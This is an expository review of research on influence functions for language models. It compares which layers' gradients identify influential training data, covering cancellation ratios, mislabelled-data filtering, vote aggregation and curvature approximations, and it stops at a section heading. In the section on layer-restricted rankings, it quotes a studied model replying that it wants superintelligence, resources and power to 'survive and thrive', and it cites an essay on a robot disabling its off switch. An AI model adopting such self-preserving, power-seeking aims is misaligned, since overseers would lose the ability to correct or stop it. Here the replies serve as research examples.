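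In the 810-million-parameter model, facts, quotations and translation have much the same profiles as in the largest model. The two role-play exceptions are a reply in which the assistant says it wants to become super intelligent and one in which it rejects a deal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness. Mathematics and code show no clear pattern, which Grosse and colleagues suggest reflects the small model's weaker generalization or lack of understanding in these subjects.

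The influential texts make this plausible. For the clips problem, the smaller model's top five texts repeat meaningless tokens such as "add", and the sixth comes from a lawsuit about clips that should have kept an elevator from falling. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text solves a trigonometry problem and the second works out the average number of friends in a small group. For binary search, a top text for the smaller model repeats the letters A, B and C, while a top text for the larger model is a binary search written in Java with ordinary variable names.

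The same change appears outside mathematics. In the query about the proposed deal, the assistant warns of "a race to the bottom". The small model's top text is an argument about parody and misinformation that happens to contain this phrase, while the large model's discusses how to give an artificial agent safe objectives. In another query, the assistant is asked for false answers and writes a spoof biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The small model's top 50 texts all share keywords with this query, such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 include political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

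Comparing profiles between the two models therefore mixes differences in the networks with differences in the texts over which the profiles are averaged. If the small model's top texts for a mathematics query aren't about mathematics, their profile can't show where that model learns from mathematical writing. A cleaner comparison would use the same texts in both models.

The queries about simple facts and famous quotations fit this explanation, since their profiles hardly change with model size. For the quotations, the top 100 texts contain nearly identical passages in every model, and for the facts, they often contain the needed information at every size. The paperclips query fits less well. Its profile leans towards the middle layers in both models, although the small model's top text is the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times and the large model's top texts are mostly essays about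 dangerous AI. So a profile can lean towards the middle layers even when the texts have no abstract connection to the query.

### Ranking texts by one third of the network

Grosse and colleagues' second experiment tested abstraction more directly. For a given query, they re-ranked the 10,000 texts with the highest full scores, summing the layer contributions from only one third of the network at a time.

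They illustrate the result with two queries for the 52-billion-parameter model. In one, a user asks the assistant about its goals. It replies that it wants to become super intelligent, gain resources and power, and defend itself from hostile agents, in order to "survive and thrive". These texts came first:

- For the upper third, a management text on "learning organizations", which must innovate quickly enough to survive and thrive in a changing business environment.
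- For the middle third, an essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.
- For the lower third, a loose collection of passages about fake video, an AI that takes over from the rulers it serves, and what humans will look like in a million years. The word "superintelligent" appears near the beginning.

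The other query is "Inflation is often measured using", completed by "the Consumer Price Index". The top text for the upper third explains how India measures retail prices with its own Consumer Price Index. The top text for the lower third is a report on American inflation in July 2018, which also names the index. The top text for the middle third covers several economic indicators, including the trade deficit, personal income and spending, consumer confidence and house prices, but never mentions the Consumer Price Index.

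Grosse and colleagues conclude that the lower and upper layers pick out texts that share tokens with the completion, while the middle layers generally pick out texts that share its theme. They add that the influence is spread over more tokens in the middle-layer texts.

The management text supports this best, because it shares almost nothing with the assistant's reply except a phrase. The other examples are less clear. In the superintelligence example, the top text for the lower layers shares a word with the reply, but it also describes an AI seizing power, which is close to the reply's theme. In the inflation example, all three texts are about economic statistics, and the middle-layer text lacks the full phrase but contains "Consumer Confidence" and "Home Price Index", which share tokens with the answer.

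The middle-layer text on inflation is "abstract" in that it relates to the query more generally, but it doesn't contain the answer. The lists for the outer layers would be more helpful for finding where the model learned that economists use the Consumer Price Index. A separate ranking also isn't always necessary to find abstract texts. The coffee-robot essay, which ranked first for the middle layers, is also the text that Grosse and colleagues show for the same query under the full score.

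### Why the outer layers might match tokens

The formula for a layer's contribution offers a partial explanation. Without the curvature correction, the contribution is a sum of products $(a \cdot a')(\delta \cdot \delta')$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output.

Near the bottom of the network, the input $a$ is still close to the embedding of the current token, so the first factor tends to be large when two texts share words. Near the top, $\delta$ depends mainly on which token should come next, so the second factor tends to be large when two texts require the same prediction. Almost any transformer should therefore show some token matching at both ends. In the middle layers, neither factor is tied as closely to a particular token, and similarity often follows the theme of a text, which is a less predictable finding.

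Grosse and colleagues explain a different result in a related way. For the query "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", the influential texts consistently mention the office before the name. To test this, they invented Zorald Pfaff, the first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and wrote training sentences about him. Sentences that gave the name last had a high influence whatever their wording. Sentences that began with the name had much less influence, and it stayed the same when the researchers removed the description of his office, so it seems to have come only from the words "Zorald Pfaff".

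They hypothesize that the model processes input words from the bottom layers upwards, but must compute the details of its next prediction in the top layers. Since the layers don't share weights, what the model learns about a name from processing it as input doesn't directly improve its predictions of that name. On this account, a text that trains the model to predict "the Consumer Price Index" after a suitable introduction should act largely in the upper layers, and the profiles for simple facts do lean that way. But the word-order experiments measured only total influence, so they don't show which layers account for the loss of influence when the order changes. A full training run might still teach a model to generalize across word order.

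### Transfer between languages

The paper contains two results about languages, and only one of them involves layers.

For each of the four models, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown query and for "Water is composed of", then measured how much the same texts influenced Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. This influence was negligible in the 810-million-parameter model and grew with model size, which suggests that larger models make more use in one language of what they have learned in another. The experiment used full influence scores, and the paper doesn't break the results down by layer.

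The second result is that translation queries have their influence in the middle layers. This is the paper's only layer evidence on cross-lingual generalization, and it is limited because the published list has only two translation queries. Both use the same paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, one translating from English to Mandarin and the other from Mandarin to English.

Translating also differs from using a fact learned in another language. The top texts for the English-to-Mandarin query mostly contain English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations, so the model can learn the correspondence from a single passage. The training text in the Korean and Turkish test is entirely in English and contains no translations.

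The influence on translation also depends on which language comes first. Grosse and colleagues report that scores fell by at least a factor of ten when they put the Mandarin before the English in the influential texts. In the example they print, the score fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin half scored 0.020 by itself. If most of the influence was originally in the middle layers, a fall of this size must include a loss in those layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the middle layers simply hold a passage's meaning independently of language, since both versions contain the same sentences.

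The water query would be a good test of whether the middle layers carry what languages have in common. In English, its influence comes more from the upper layers. If the middle layers do carry what is shared, an English text's influence on the Korean version of the query should stay about as large in those layers and shrink in the upper ones, where the model has to produce Korean words for hydrogen and oxygen. The test would take little extra compute, because the calculation that gives the full score also gives each layer's contribution.

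Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) offer some further evidence of transfer in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and found that the texts containing the answer to a factual question were often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. They too used scores summed over the layers.

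### Limits of the design

The researchers chose the queries by hand. The published list has two translation queries, two mathematics problems, two pieces of code, one physics question, six quotations, seven simple facts, six role-play replies and three others. A profile for "mathematics" therefore depends on how the model responds to two school word problems.

The kinds of query also differ in the length of their completions, which are a few words for simple facts but often several sentences for mathematics, translation and role-play. Length can't fully explain the profiles, because some of the memorized quotations are long too, and the paper reports that influence for such queries falls more in the upper layers. A more serious rival explanation is that quotations and simple facts have training texts that contain the completion word for word, so the profiles might reflect how closely the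 texts match the completion rather than the ability the model needs. One could check this by comparing, for a single factual query, the profiles of texts that contain the answer with those of texts on the same subject that don't.

Grosse and colleagues judged how abstract a connection was by reading the texts, and for the layer-restricted rankings they print only one text per third of the network for each of two queries. In a somewhat more independent check elsewhere in the paper, crowdworkers summarized top texts for seven queries, described how they related to the query, and found most of them relevant. The instructions told the crowdworkers that the texts might have influenced the chatbot and that some connections might be subtle, which could have encouraged them to find a link. These texts were also chosen using full influence scores, not layer-restricted ones. A straightforward extension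 would be to have readers rate texts without knowing which third of the network was used to rank them.

The restricted rankings also start from the 10,000 texts with the highest full scores, at most a thousandth of those the researchers scanned. A text that scores 8 in the lower layers and −7 in the upper layers has a total of only 1, so it might not make the list, even if no other text acts more strongly in the lower layers. Selecting texts by their full scores first probably makes the three rankings more alike than they would be if each came from a separate search of the whole sample. The contrast that Grosse and colleagues found could therefore be larger in an unrestricted search, or other kinds of text could come first.

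The profiles also leave out the attention weights, and updates to those weights could have a different profile from updates to the MLPs. This matters for translation because the model has to connect each Mandarin word to the right part of an English sentence, and the MLPs can't do that by themselves.

### Later work on other models

No known preprint from 2025 or 2026 replicates these profiles, on open or closed models. This is a little surprising, since Kronfluence can report scores by layer, and other researchers who still use the same approximation already calculate most of what a layer profile needs. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies the approximation to reasoning, again using only the MLP parameters and treating the layers as independent. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses Kronfluence to fit EK-FAC blocks to MLP layers.

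Ruis and colleagues come closest to testing the contrast between facts and reasoning, but they did not split influence by layer. For each of two models, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top 500 documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. In the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The top documents for reasoning questions often showed a procedure instead, such as code for calculating the slope of a line. For most of the mathematical tasks, a document's influence on one question helped predict its influence on another question of the same type with different numbers.

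These results support a distinction between texts that share an answer with the query and texts that share a method. Grosse and colleagues drew a similar distinction between outer and middle layers. We would need a layer profile of the Cohere models to determine whether the two distinctions coincide there. Ruis and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed. They suggest future work on how attention interacts with the rather low influence they found for reasoning, because earlier research had located some forms of reasoning in attention heads.

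*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that attention weights made up 25 per cent of the analysed parameters but 14.5 per cent of the total influence, which is about half the influence per parameter of the MLP weights. Leaving attention out lowered the measured quality of the influence estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper treats this as support for using only the MLPs when compute is scarce. That is reasonable for finding influential texts, but leaving out attention could distort a layer profile. If the MLP influence were even over depth and all the attention influence fell in the middle third of the layers, that third would have 43 per cent of the total influence, but an MLP-only profile would show 33 per cent.

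*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that in Qwen and Llama models, attention layers performed about as well as MLP layers for attribution. Scores calculated from only every fifth or sixth layer correlated above 0.9 with the original scores in almost all settings, so neighbouring layers seem to carry much the same information about which texts matter. The bottom, middle and top of the network could still differ from each other, because a sample of every sixth layer includes all three regions. The correlation was lower, at 0.6 to 0.7, for a medical dataset and for GSM8K, the source of the mathematics queries in the original profiles. This could mean that influence on mathematics is concentrated in fewer layers, but the medical result has no such obvious explanation.

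Small open models may be poorly suited to a replication. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) tried one of the original queries, in which a user asks the assistant about its objective function, on the open model Pythia-2.8B. EK-FAC and the paper's own method both performed poorly, and shared tokens accounted for much of the influence. The paper says this may be due to the model's size, the small pool of 400 training texts, or the way its software combined scores over the completion. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, so a replication would have to compute each layer profile several times to distinguish a real pattern from variation between runs.

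Two later studies compare layers, but with other methods and for other purposes. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues found evidence pointing to the bottom of the network for memorized passages in Pythia-1B, whereas influence for quotations in the 52-billion-parameter model tended toward the upper layers. Their study included the embeddings and didn't use EK-FAC, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) compares how well different layers estimate influence and favours middle-layer attention weights, which the original profiles left out.

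## Which layers' scores best identify the training data that matters?

Researchers who just want to know which training examples matter often save compute by scoring them with only a few layers. For years they mostly chose the last layer. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread evenly across layers on average, which gives some reason to doubt that choice.

A retraining test can show whether such a shortcut works, because removing the examples that good scores pick out should change the retrained model. Two papers with nearly opposite titles report such tests and recommend different layers. Both mainly cover models fine-tuned to sort texts into a few classes, so their results may not hold for pretraining data or for models that write text.

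### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues argued in 2022 that scores from the last layer are poor because the influences of different training examples cancel there. For example, a classifier might label reviews as positive or negative using one weight for each word and one bias. A positive review containing "good" pushes the bias up, and a negative review containing "awful" pushes it down by the same amount, so the bias ends up where it started. Yet both reviews have large gradients on the bias, and the gradient dot product gives each review a strong negative influence on the other, although they have no words in common.

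To measure this for a group of weights $W$, Yeh and colleagues define the cancellation ratio:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W L(z_i,\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}$$

The numerator adds up the sizes of the training examples' pushes on $W$ at each checkpoint. The denominator adds up how far $W$ moved between checkpoints. If ten examples each push a weight by 1 in the same direction, the weight moves by 10 and the ratio is 1. If six push one way and four the other, it moves by 2 and the ratio is 5.

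The ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles from the AGnews dataset into four topics.

They then tested the scores by retraining. For a given test article, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and recorded the change in the probability of the correct topic. They did the same with the lowest-scoring examples, repeated both tests for several numbers of removed examples, and averaged the changes for each test. If the scores are good, removing the highest-scoring examples should lower the probability, because the model loses the examples that supported the right answer, and removing the lowest-scoring examples should raise it. Leaving the biases out of the scores improved the average change from −0.036 to −0.065 when the highest-scoring examples were removed, and from 0.011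 to 0.046 when the lowest-scoring examples were removed.

The results for single layers, without biases, were:

| Layers scored | Cancellation ratio | Similarity between gradients | Effect of removing top examples | Effect of removing bottom examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First (word embeddings) | 1863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3126 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
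| Last | 2966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2368 | | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two lower layers have lower ratios and better scores. But this is one small network with four layers, and many other properties of a layer also change with depth. The score from all four layers does about as well as the score from the first layer alone, even though it includes the two upper layers, whose own scores are poor.

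Yeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call shared logic. By the last layer, the network has reduced each text to a few features that many texts share, so gradients there are more similar. The similarity column supports this, but similarity doesn't easily explain cancellation, because gradients that point the same way add up. For the influences to cancel, many pairs of gradients must also point in opposite directions, and an average similarity doesn't show how many do.

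Their evidence that last-layer scores distinguish poorly between examples is more direct. On a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, the training comment that ranked first for one test comment was among the top 20 or bottom 20 for 39 of 40 test comments. On average, 49 of the top 100 training comments for a test comment were also in the top 100 when ranked only by how strongly the loss responded to the model's output, which doesn't depend on the test comment.

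### Scoring through the word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed TracIn-WE, which applies TracIn to the word embeddings alone. The embedding layer holds one vector for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. A text gives a nonzero gradient only to the vectors of words it contains, so the dot product reduces to a sum over the words that the query and the training text share:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z) = -\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{both texts}} \nabla_w f \cdot \nabla_w L(z)$$

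Here $\nabla_w$ keeps only the entries for the embedding of word $w$, and the formula omits the sum over checkpoints and learning rates for brevity. The layer is large, with 23 million weights in BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, but the calculation is quick because two sentences usually share only a few words. A faster variant keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each text.

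Each term in the formula depends on context as well as matching words, because the gradient reaches the embeddings through all the layers above. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with sentence pairs for MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The gradients for "not" had a dot product of 0.34 between a pair containing "I do not like him" and one containing "I do not like to read", but −0.05 between the first pair and one containing "not only", where "not" doesn't negate anything. Every input also has a start marker and an end marker, so two texts with no words in common still share two embeddings. The gradients for these markers had a dot product of 1.15 for two such texts with similar meanings and −0.05 for two with dissimilar meanings. These examples show what the method can detect, but not how often it does so, because Yeh and colleagues wrote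 them themselves.

The retraining tests are better evidence. With BERT models, removing the training examples that TracIn-WE ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.100 on the toxic comments and 0.166 on AGnews. Removing those ranked highest by TracIn on the last layer lowered it by only 0.013 and 0.021. On MNLI, removing the top examples from the faster variant lowered the probability by 0.198, while removing those from the last-layer method raised it by 0.006. Yeh and colleagues put the advantage over last-layer methods at four to ten times.

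The advantage was smaller on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Removing the lowest-ranked comments raised the probability by 0.033 with TracIn-WE and by 0.023 with the best last-layer method. Both figures have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance.

Word overlap explains part of the gain on the easier tasks. Yeh and colleagues also tried a crude score that replaces last-layer similarity with a count of shared words, weighted towards rare ones. Removing the top-scoring training examples lowered the probability by 0.067 on the toxic comments, far more than with any last-layer method. On MNLI the effect was almost zero (0.004), since one "not" can reverse the answer there.

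They also looked for influence between texts with few words in common by restricting the search to the tenth of the toxic-comment training data that overlapped least with the query. After ordinary training, no method found examples whose removal had the expected effect. When they repeated the test with the embeddings kept fixed during training, TracIn-WE did better than the last-layer methods, though all the effects were small. They suggest that a model with fixed embeddings can't learn separately about two words that start with the same embedding, so what it learns from one carries over to the other.

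The most useful result for correcting a model comes from a test on 40 comments that BERT had narrowly misclassified. Removing the 50 training examples that TracIn-WE's faster variant ranked lowest and retraining fixed the mistake 73 per cent of the time. Choosing the examples with a last-layer influence function instead fixed it 33 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 30 per cent from retraining without removing anything.

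In all the BERT and RoBERTa experiments, Yeh and colleagues compared the embeddings only with the last layer. They tested the layers in between only in the small convolutional network. This is understandable, since the MNLI results alone took 19,800 fine-tuning runs. But their title compares only the first and last layers, and a layer in the middle of a transformer could be better than either.

### Mislabelled data in larger models

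*First is Not Really Better Than Last*, by Dmytro Vitel and Anshuman Chhabra, fills this gap. They used four models with 355 million to about 7 billion parameters (RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B) and eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random.

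The researchers fine-tuned each model on the noisy data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Then they scored every training example by its average influence on 500 validation examples, deleted the 30 per cent with the lowest scores, and trained again from the start. They judged each layer's scores by the retrained model's accuracy on test data. They ran everything with ten random seeds and compared the results with two baselines. One deletes 30 per cent of the examples at random. The other uses the true labels to delete all the mislabelled examples and enough correctly labelled ones to reach 30 per cent.

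Vitel and Chhabra test which examples harm performance on the task as a whole, whereas Yeh and colleagues tested which examples changed the answer to one query.

Vitel and Chhabra's slides show that they attached small adapters to the query and value matrices of each attention layer. The query matrix helps decide which tokens a head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. The adapters use LoRA, which freezes the original matrix and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. Training changes only A and B, along with the classification head, the final part that turns the model's output into a class. In RoBERTa-Large this leaves 1.5 million trainable weights. When Vitel and Chhabra write about attention layers, they mean these adapters. They did not score the MLPs, so their results can't confirm or contradict the middle-layer peaks that Grosse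 and colleagues found in MLP weights.

They froze the word embeddings as well, but still computed gradients for them and included them in the comparison.

They calculated influence in three ways. The first is the gradient dot product, which they call TracIn, although they use one checkpoint and Yeh and colleagues summed over several. The second is the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores their size. The third, DataInf, adds a curvature correction that works best for small sets of weights such as adapters. They state that the Hessian for the usual classification loss is block-diagonal, with one block for each layer, but in general this is only an approximation, the same one that Grosse and colleagues made. It affects only the DataInf results, since the other two methods don't use curvature.

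### Does cancellation predict which layers work?

Vitel and Chhabra found almost no relation between a layer's cancellation ratio and the model's accuracy after filtering. When they grouped the results by layer, the rank correlations ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. If high cancellation made a layer unreliable, these should all have been clearly negative.

One reason they give is that the ratio for a whole layer hides large differences between its weights. The embeddings had the lowest average ratio in every model they report, between 2.2 and 3.5, but the gradients of some individual embedding weights cancelled completely.

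They also prove that a weight with high cancellation can sometimes improve the scores. Suppose a mislabelled example and a clean one have gradients of 1 and −0.5 on one weight, and of 3 and −3 on a second. The gradients on the second weight cancel completely, so its ratio is infinite. If the query's gradient is 1 on the first weight, that weight alone separates the two scores by 1.5. If the query's gradient is also 1 on the second weight, including it widens the gap to 7.5, because the two examples' gradients there are far apart even though they sum to zero. If the query's gradient on the second weight is −0.3 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.3.

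So the theorem shows only that high cancellation doesn't always hurt, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that it sometimes does. But the example also suggests why cancellation matters less in their experiment. Mislabelled examples push the model against the correctly labelled ones, and the weights that the two kinds push in opposite directions are useful for finding bad labels.

The two papers use slightly different ratios. Yeh and colleagues divided by how far the weights moved during training. Vitel and Chhabra measured the ratio at a single checkpoint, and because their embeddings never moved, Yeh and colleagues' denominator would have been zero for that layer. The weak correlations are evidence against using the ratio as a general guide to choosing layers, but they aren't a direct test of the version that Yeh and colleagues computed.

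### The layers that found the bad labels

The next table shows how often each group of layers beat the others when Vitel and Chhabra compared them on the same task and random seed. They divided the attention layers into four equal groups. Each cell gives the win rate for the gradient dot product, then for DataInf, which takes too much compute to run on the embeddings.

| Layers scored | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
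|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.54 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.40 / – | 0.50 / – |
| Lowest quarter | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| Top quarter | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

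The classification head did badly nearly everywhere, so the two papers agree about the last layer. They also agree more about the first layer than their titles suggest. The gradient dot product is the closest method to the one Yeh and colleagues used. With it, the embeddings were the best choice in RoBERTa-Large and did better than the upper half of the attention layers in Llama and Mistral. The variant restricted to ten words did even better in the two larger models, Llama (0.56) and Mistral (0.58).

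Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are the best choice. For the three larger models, "lower half" would describe their results better, since the best-performing group of layers is usually the lowest or second-lowest quarter. In RoBERTa-Large, DataInf did best with the top quarter.

On Llama-3.2 1B, filtering by scores averaged over a group of layers never did better than deleting examples at random. Many mislabelled examples had some of the highest scores, so the filter kept them. Vitel and Chhabra think this is because the model has only 16 attention layers, compared with 24 to 32 in the other models. They tested only one model this shallow, so they can't tell whether the cause is its depth or something else unusual about it.

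### Rank and Vote

Scores from several layers have to be combined somehow, and the usual way is to add or average them. This lets a layer with large gradients outweigh all the others. Vitel and Chhabra propose two rules that use only the order of the training examples:

- Rank orders the training examples separately for each layer and each validation example, then adds up each example's positions.
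- Vote gives $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring example in each of these orderings, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The filter then removes the examples with the most votes. In the main experiments, $k$ equals the number of examples to remove.

Suppose there are three training examples and one validation example, and the filter has to remove one of them.

| Training example | Lower layer | Middle layer | Head | Sum | Sum of positions | Votes ($k=1$) |
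|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mislabelled | −2 | −3 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Clean A | 1 | 2 | −10 | −7 | 6 | 1 |
| Clean B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The plain sum removes Clean A because the head has by far the largest numbers. Rank and Vote both remove the mislabelled example, which comes last in two of the three layers.

In the experiments, Vote usually helped the gradient dot product and DataInf, while Rank was less reliable. The effect was greatest in Mistral 7B. These are its test accuracies on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, after filtering with the gradient dot product:

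| Layers scored | Average | Vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| Embeddings | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Layers 0–7 | 80.4 | 83.5 |
| Layers 8–15 | 78.8 | 83.8 |
| Layers 16–23 | 74.4 | 83.6 |
| Layers 24–31 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Classification head | 71.0 | 83.8 |
| All | 72.1 | 84.4 |

Random deletion gave 76.9 per cent, and deleting all the mislabelled examples gave 87.1. With averaging, the score from all layers did hardly better than the score from the head alone, and both did worse than random deletion. The head's large gradients seem to have outweighed those of the other layers. *Do influence functions work on large language models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that several influence methods were poor at tasks such as detecting harmful data. Vitel and Chhabra note that it averaged over all layers, so a better choice or combination of layers might have given better results.

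With Vote, the differences between layers on QNLI almost disappeared, and the head went from worst to joint second. Its gradients already contained enough information to find the bad labels, but averaging over the validation examples had hidden it. Vote had a similar effect on other tasks. The head did at least as well as layers 0–7 on five of the eight tasks, though the lower layers still led by more than four points on two others. Much of the evidence that some layers are better than others therefore reflects the averaging as well as the layers themselves.

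Rank and Vote also differ from averaging by ignoring validation examples that the model gets wrong. This difference probably isn't the main reason for Vote's success, because Rank ignores the same examples and raised the head's accuracy on QNLI to only 72.3 per cent.

A more likely reason is that, in a two-class task, a training example labelled "yes" pushes the head towards "yes", which helps every validation example whose answer is "yes" and hurts the others. Its effects on the two groups largely cancel in an average, and so do its positions in Rank. Vote counts only the low end of each ordering, where examples with large gradients get many votes. Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients because the model fits them badly. This would also explain why Vote lowered the win rate of cosine similarity in all four groups of Mistral's attention layers, since cosine similarity discards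 the size of the gradients. If this explanation is right, Vote finds bad labels partly by finding examples with a high loss, which doesn't require knowing how they influence other examples.

### The Noise Detection Rate

Retraining a model for every choice of layer takes a great deal of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra proposed a substitute, the Noise Detection Rate. It is the share of all mislabelled examples that fall in the part of the ranking to be deleted. Of 4,500 training examples, 900 have wrong labels and the filter deletes 1,350. If 540 of the 900 are among those deleted, the rate is 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for random deletion.

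For averaged scores, the rate had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 with accuracy after retraining. With Vote in Mistral 7B, the correlation rose to 0.8 or 0.9 for every method except cosine similarity. The rate predicts accuracy much better than the cancellation ratio does, as you'd expect from a measure of how much of the damage the filter has removed. But computing it requires knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers who flipped the labels themselves have this information, but people with real data usually want influence scores because they lack it.

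The rate can also be used to compare individual adapter matrices. In all four models, scores from the B matrix on the value projection identified the most mislabelled examples, and Vitel and Chhabra recommend using this matrix. It exists only in models fine-tuned with LoRA, so the advice doesn't apply directly to pretraining.

In an appendix, Vitel and Chhabra repeated the layer comparison without any wrong labels. They used datasets of grammar and mathematics instructions divided into categories, and checked whether the most influential training examples for a test question came from the same category as the question. Their methods included EK-FAC and one that compares the model's internal states without using gradients. In Qwen and Mistral, the lower layers did worst, results were generally best around layers 20 to 24, and the last attention layers usually did worse again. They take this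 as further support for their view that the first layers are not the best. But layers 20 to 24 are in the upper half of both models, while the best layers for finding wrong labels in Mistral were in the lower half, so the best layer seems to depend on what one is looking for.

They also found that scores from neighbouring layers agree closely, but scores from the early, middle and late parts of a network agree only weakly. Computing influence from only one of these parts may therefore miss examples that score highly in another.

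In *LayerIF*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), including Chhabra, use influence to rate the layers themselves. They compute the influence of training examples on validation loss separately for each layer and turn the results into a quality score for that layer on a given task. They use the scores to decide how many adapters to give each layer and how many of its weights to remove when shrinking the model, and report consistent gains in task performance. The scores help decide where a model needs more or less capacity, but they don't show where a particular example had its effect, because each score combines the influence of many examples.

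### Do high-scoring examples have the right property?

Researchers know which examples the scores should identify when labels have been flipped, but they usually don't know this for ordinary language data. Sindlinger and colleagues work around this problem with their pairs of models, one trained on all the text and the other trained without the sentences that have a chosen property.

One of their properties is the correct use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". They check that the first model gives this sentence a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself", and that the second model doesn't. If both hold, the ability must have come from the removed sentences, and an influence method should rank them highly. They do the same for three other grammatical patterns and for facts such as the capital of Poland, with training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens.

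They rank the training sentences in two ways. The ordinary ranking uses influence on the correct sentence. The other subtracts influence on the incorrect sentence, which largely cancels out what the two sentences share, such as the boy and the injury. A training sentence about injured boys could rank high in the first ranking, but it would rank high in the second only if it was relevant to the choice of pronoun.

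Some of the high-scoring sentences lacked the property, but this isn't always a failure of the influence method. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data and found that the model still learned the construction from related ones. A high-scoring sentence without the property might be indirect evidence of this kind, or it might only share a topic with the query.

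Their main comparison is between ways of approximating the curvature, but the same design could be used to compare layers. One could rank the training sentences by each layer's contribution alone and see which layer best recovers the sentences that taught the pattern. This would be a more relevant test of the claim that middle layers carry abstract generalization than flipped labels, because it involves something the model learned in pretraining.

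### Detecting data and locating its effect

Even if such a test showed that one layer's scores clearly worked best, the sentences might not have acted in that layer. For example, Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings during training, so mislabelled examples can't have done their damage there. Yet filtering Mistral's QNLI data with scores from the embeddings worked better than deleting examples at random.

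This is possible because the gradient at the embeddings has passed back through every layer above, so it can show that an example conflicts with the others even if training changes only those upper layers. To find which layers the wrong labels affect, one could freeze one group of layers at a time during fine-tuning and check whether the model still learns the wrong answers.

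## How much of the split comes from the curvature approximation?

We can compute a layer profile from the influence formula without any new training runs, whereas freezing layers requires one for every group of layers. But the formula gives one term per layer only if we set the curvature between layers to zero, and this approximation can change the shape of the profile.

### The terms between layers

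Write $M = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ for the inverse of the full damped curvature matrix, and $M_{ij}$ for the part of it that links layers $i$ and $j$. With $q$ and $r$ as before, the influence score is a sum over pairs of layers:

$$q^\top M r = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} q_i^\top M_{ij}\, r_j$$

For a network divided into nine groups of layers, this makes 81 terms. Nine of them pair a group with itself, and the other 72 link different groups. The change in one layer's weights is proportional to

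$$\Delta\theta_i \propto -\sum_{j} M_{ij}\, r_j$$

so it depends on the training gradients in all the other layers as well as its own.

The block-diagonal approximation drops the 72 cross terms. It also changes the nine that remain. If $o$ stands for all layers other than $i$, the true diagonal part of the inverse is

$$M_{ii} = \left(G_{ii}+\lambda I - G_{io}(G_{oo}+\lambda I)^{-1}G_{oi}\right)^{-1}$$

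Adjusting the other layers can offset some of the increase in loss from moving layer $i$, which makes layer $i$ easier to move. The subtracted term measures this offset. The approximation leaves the term out, which amounts to holding the other layers fixed while layer $i$ responds.

How much this matters depends on the off-diagonal parts of $G$. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write them as

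$$G_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[J_i^\top H_{\hat y}\, J_j\right]$$

where $J_i$ lists how fast the outputs change with the weights of layer $i$. The expression compares the changes that two layers can make to the model's outputs. It is large if one layer can imitate the other, and zero if they never move the outputs in a similar way. All the layers of a transformer add to the same residual stream, so one would expect at least some overlap.

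### A network with two weights

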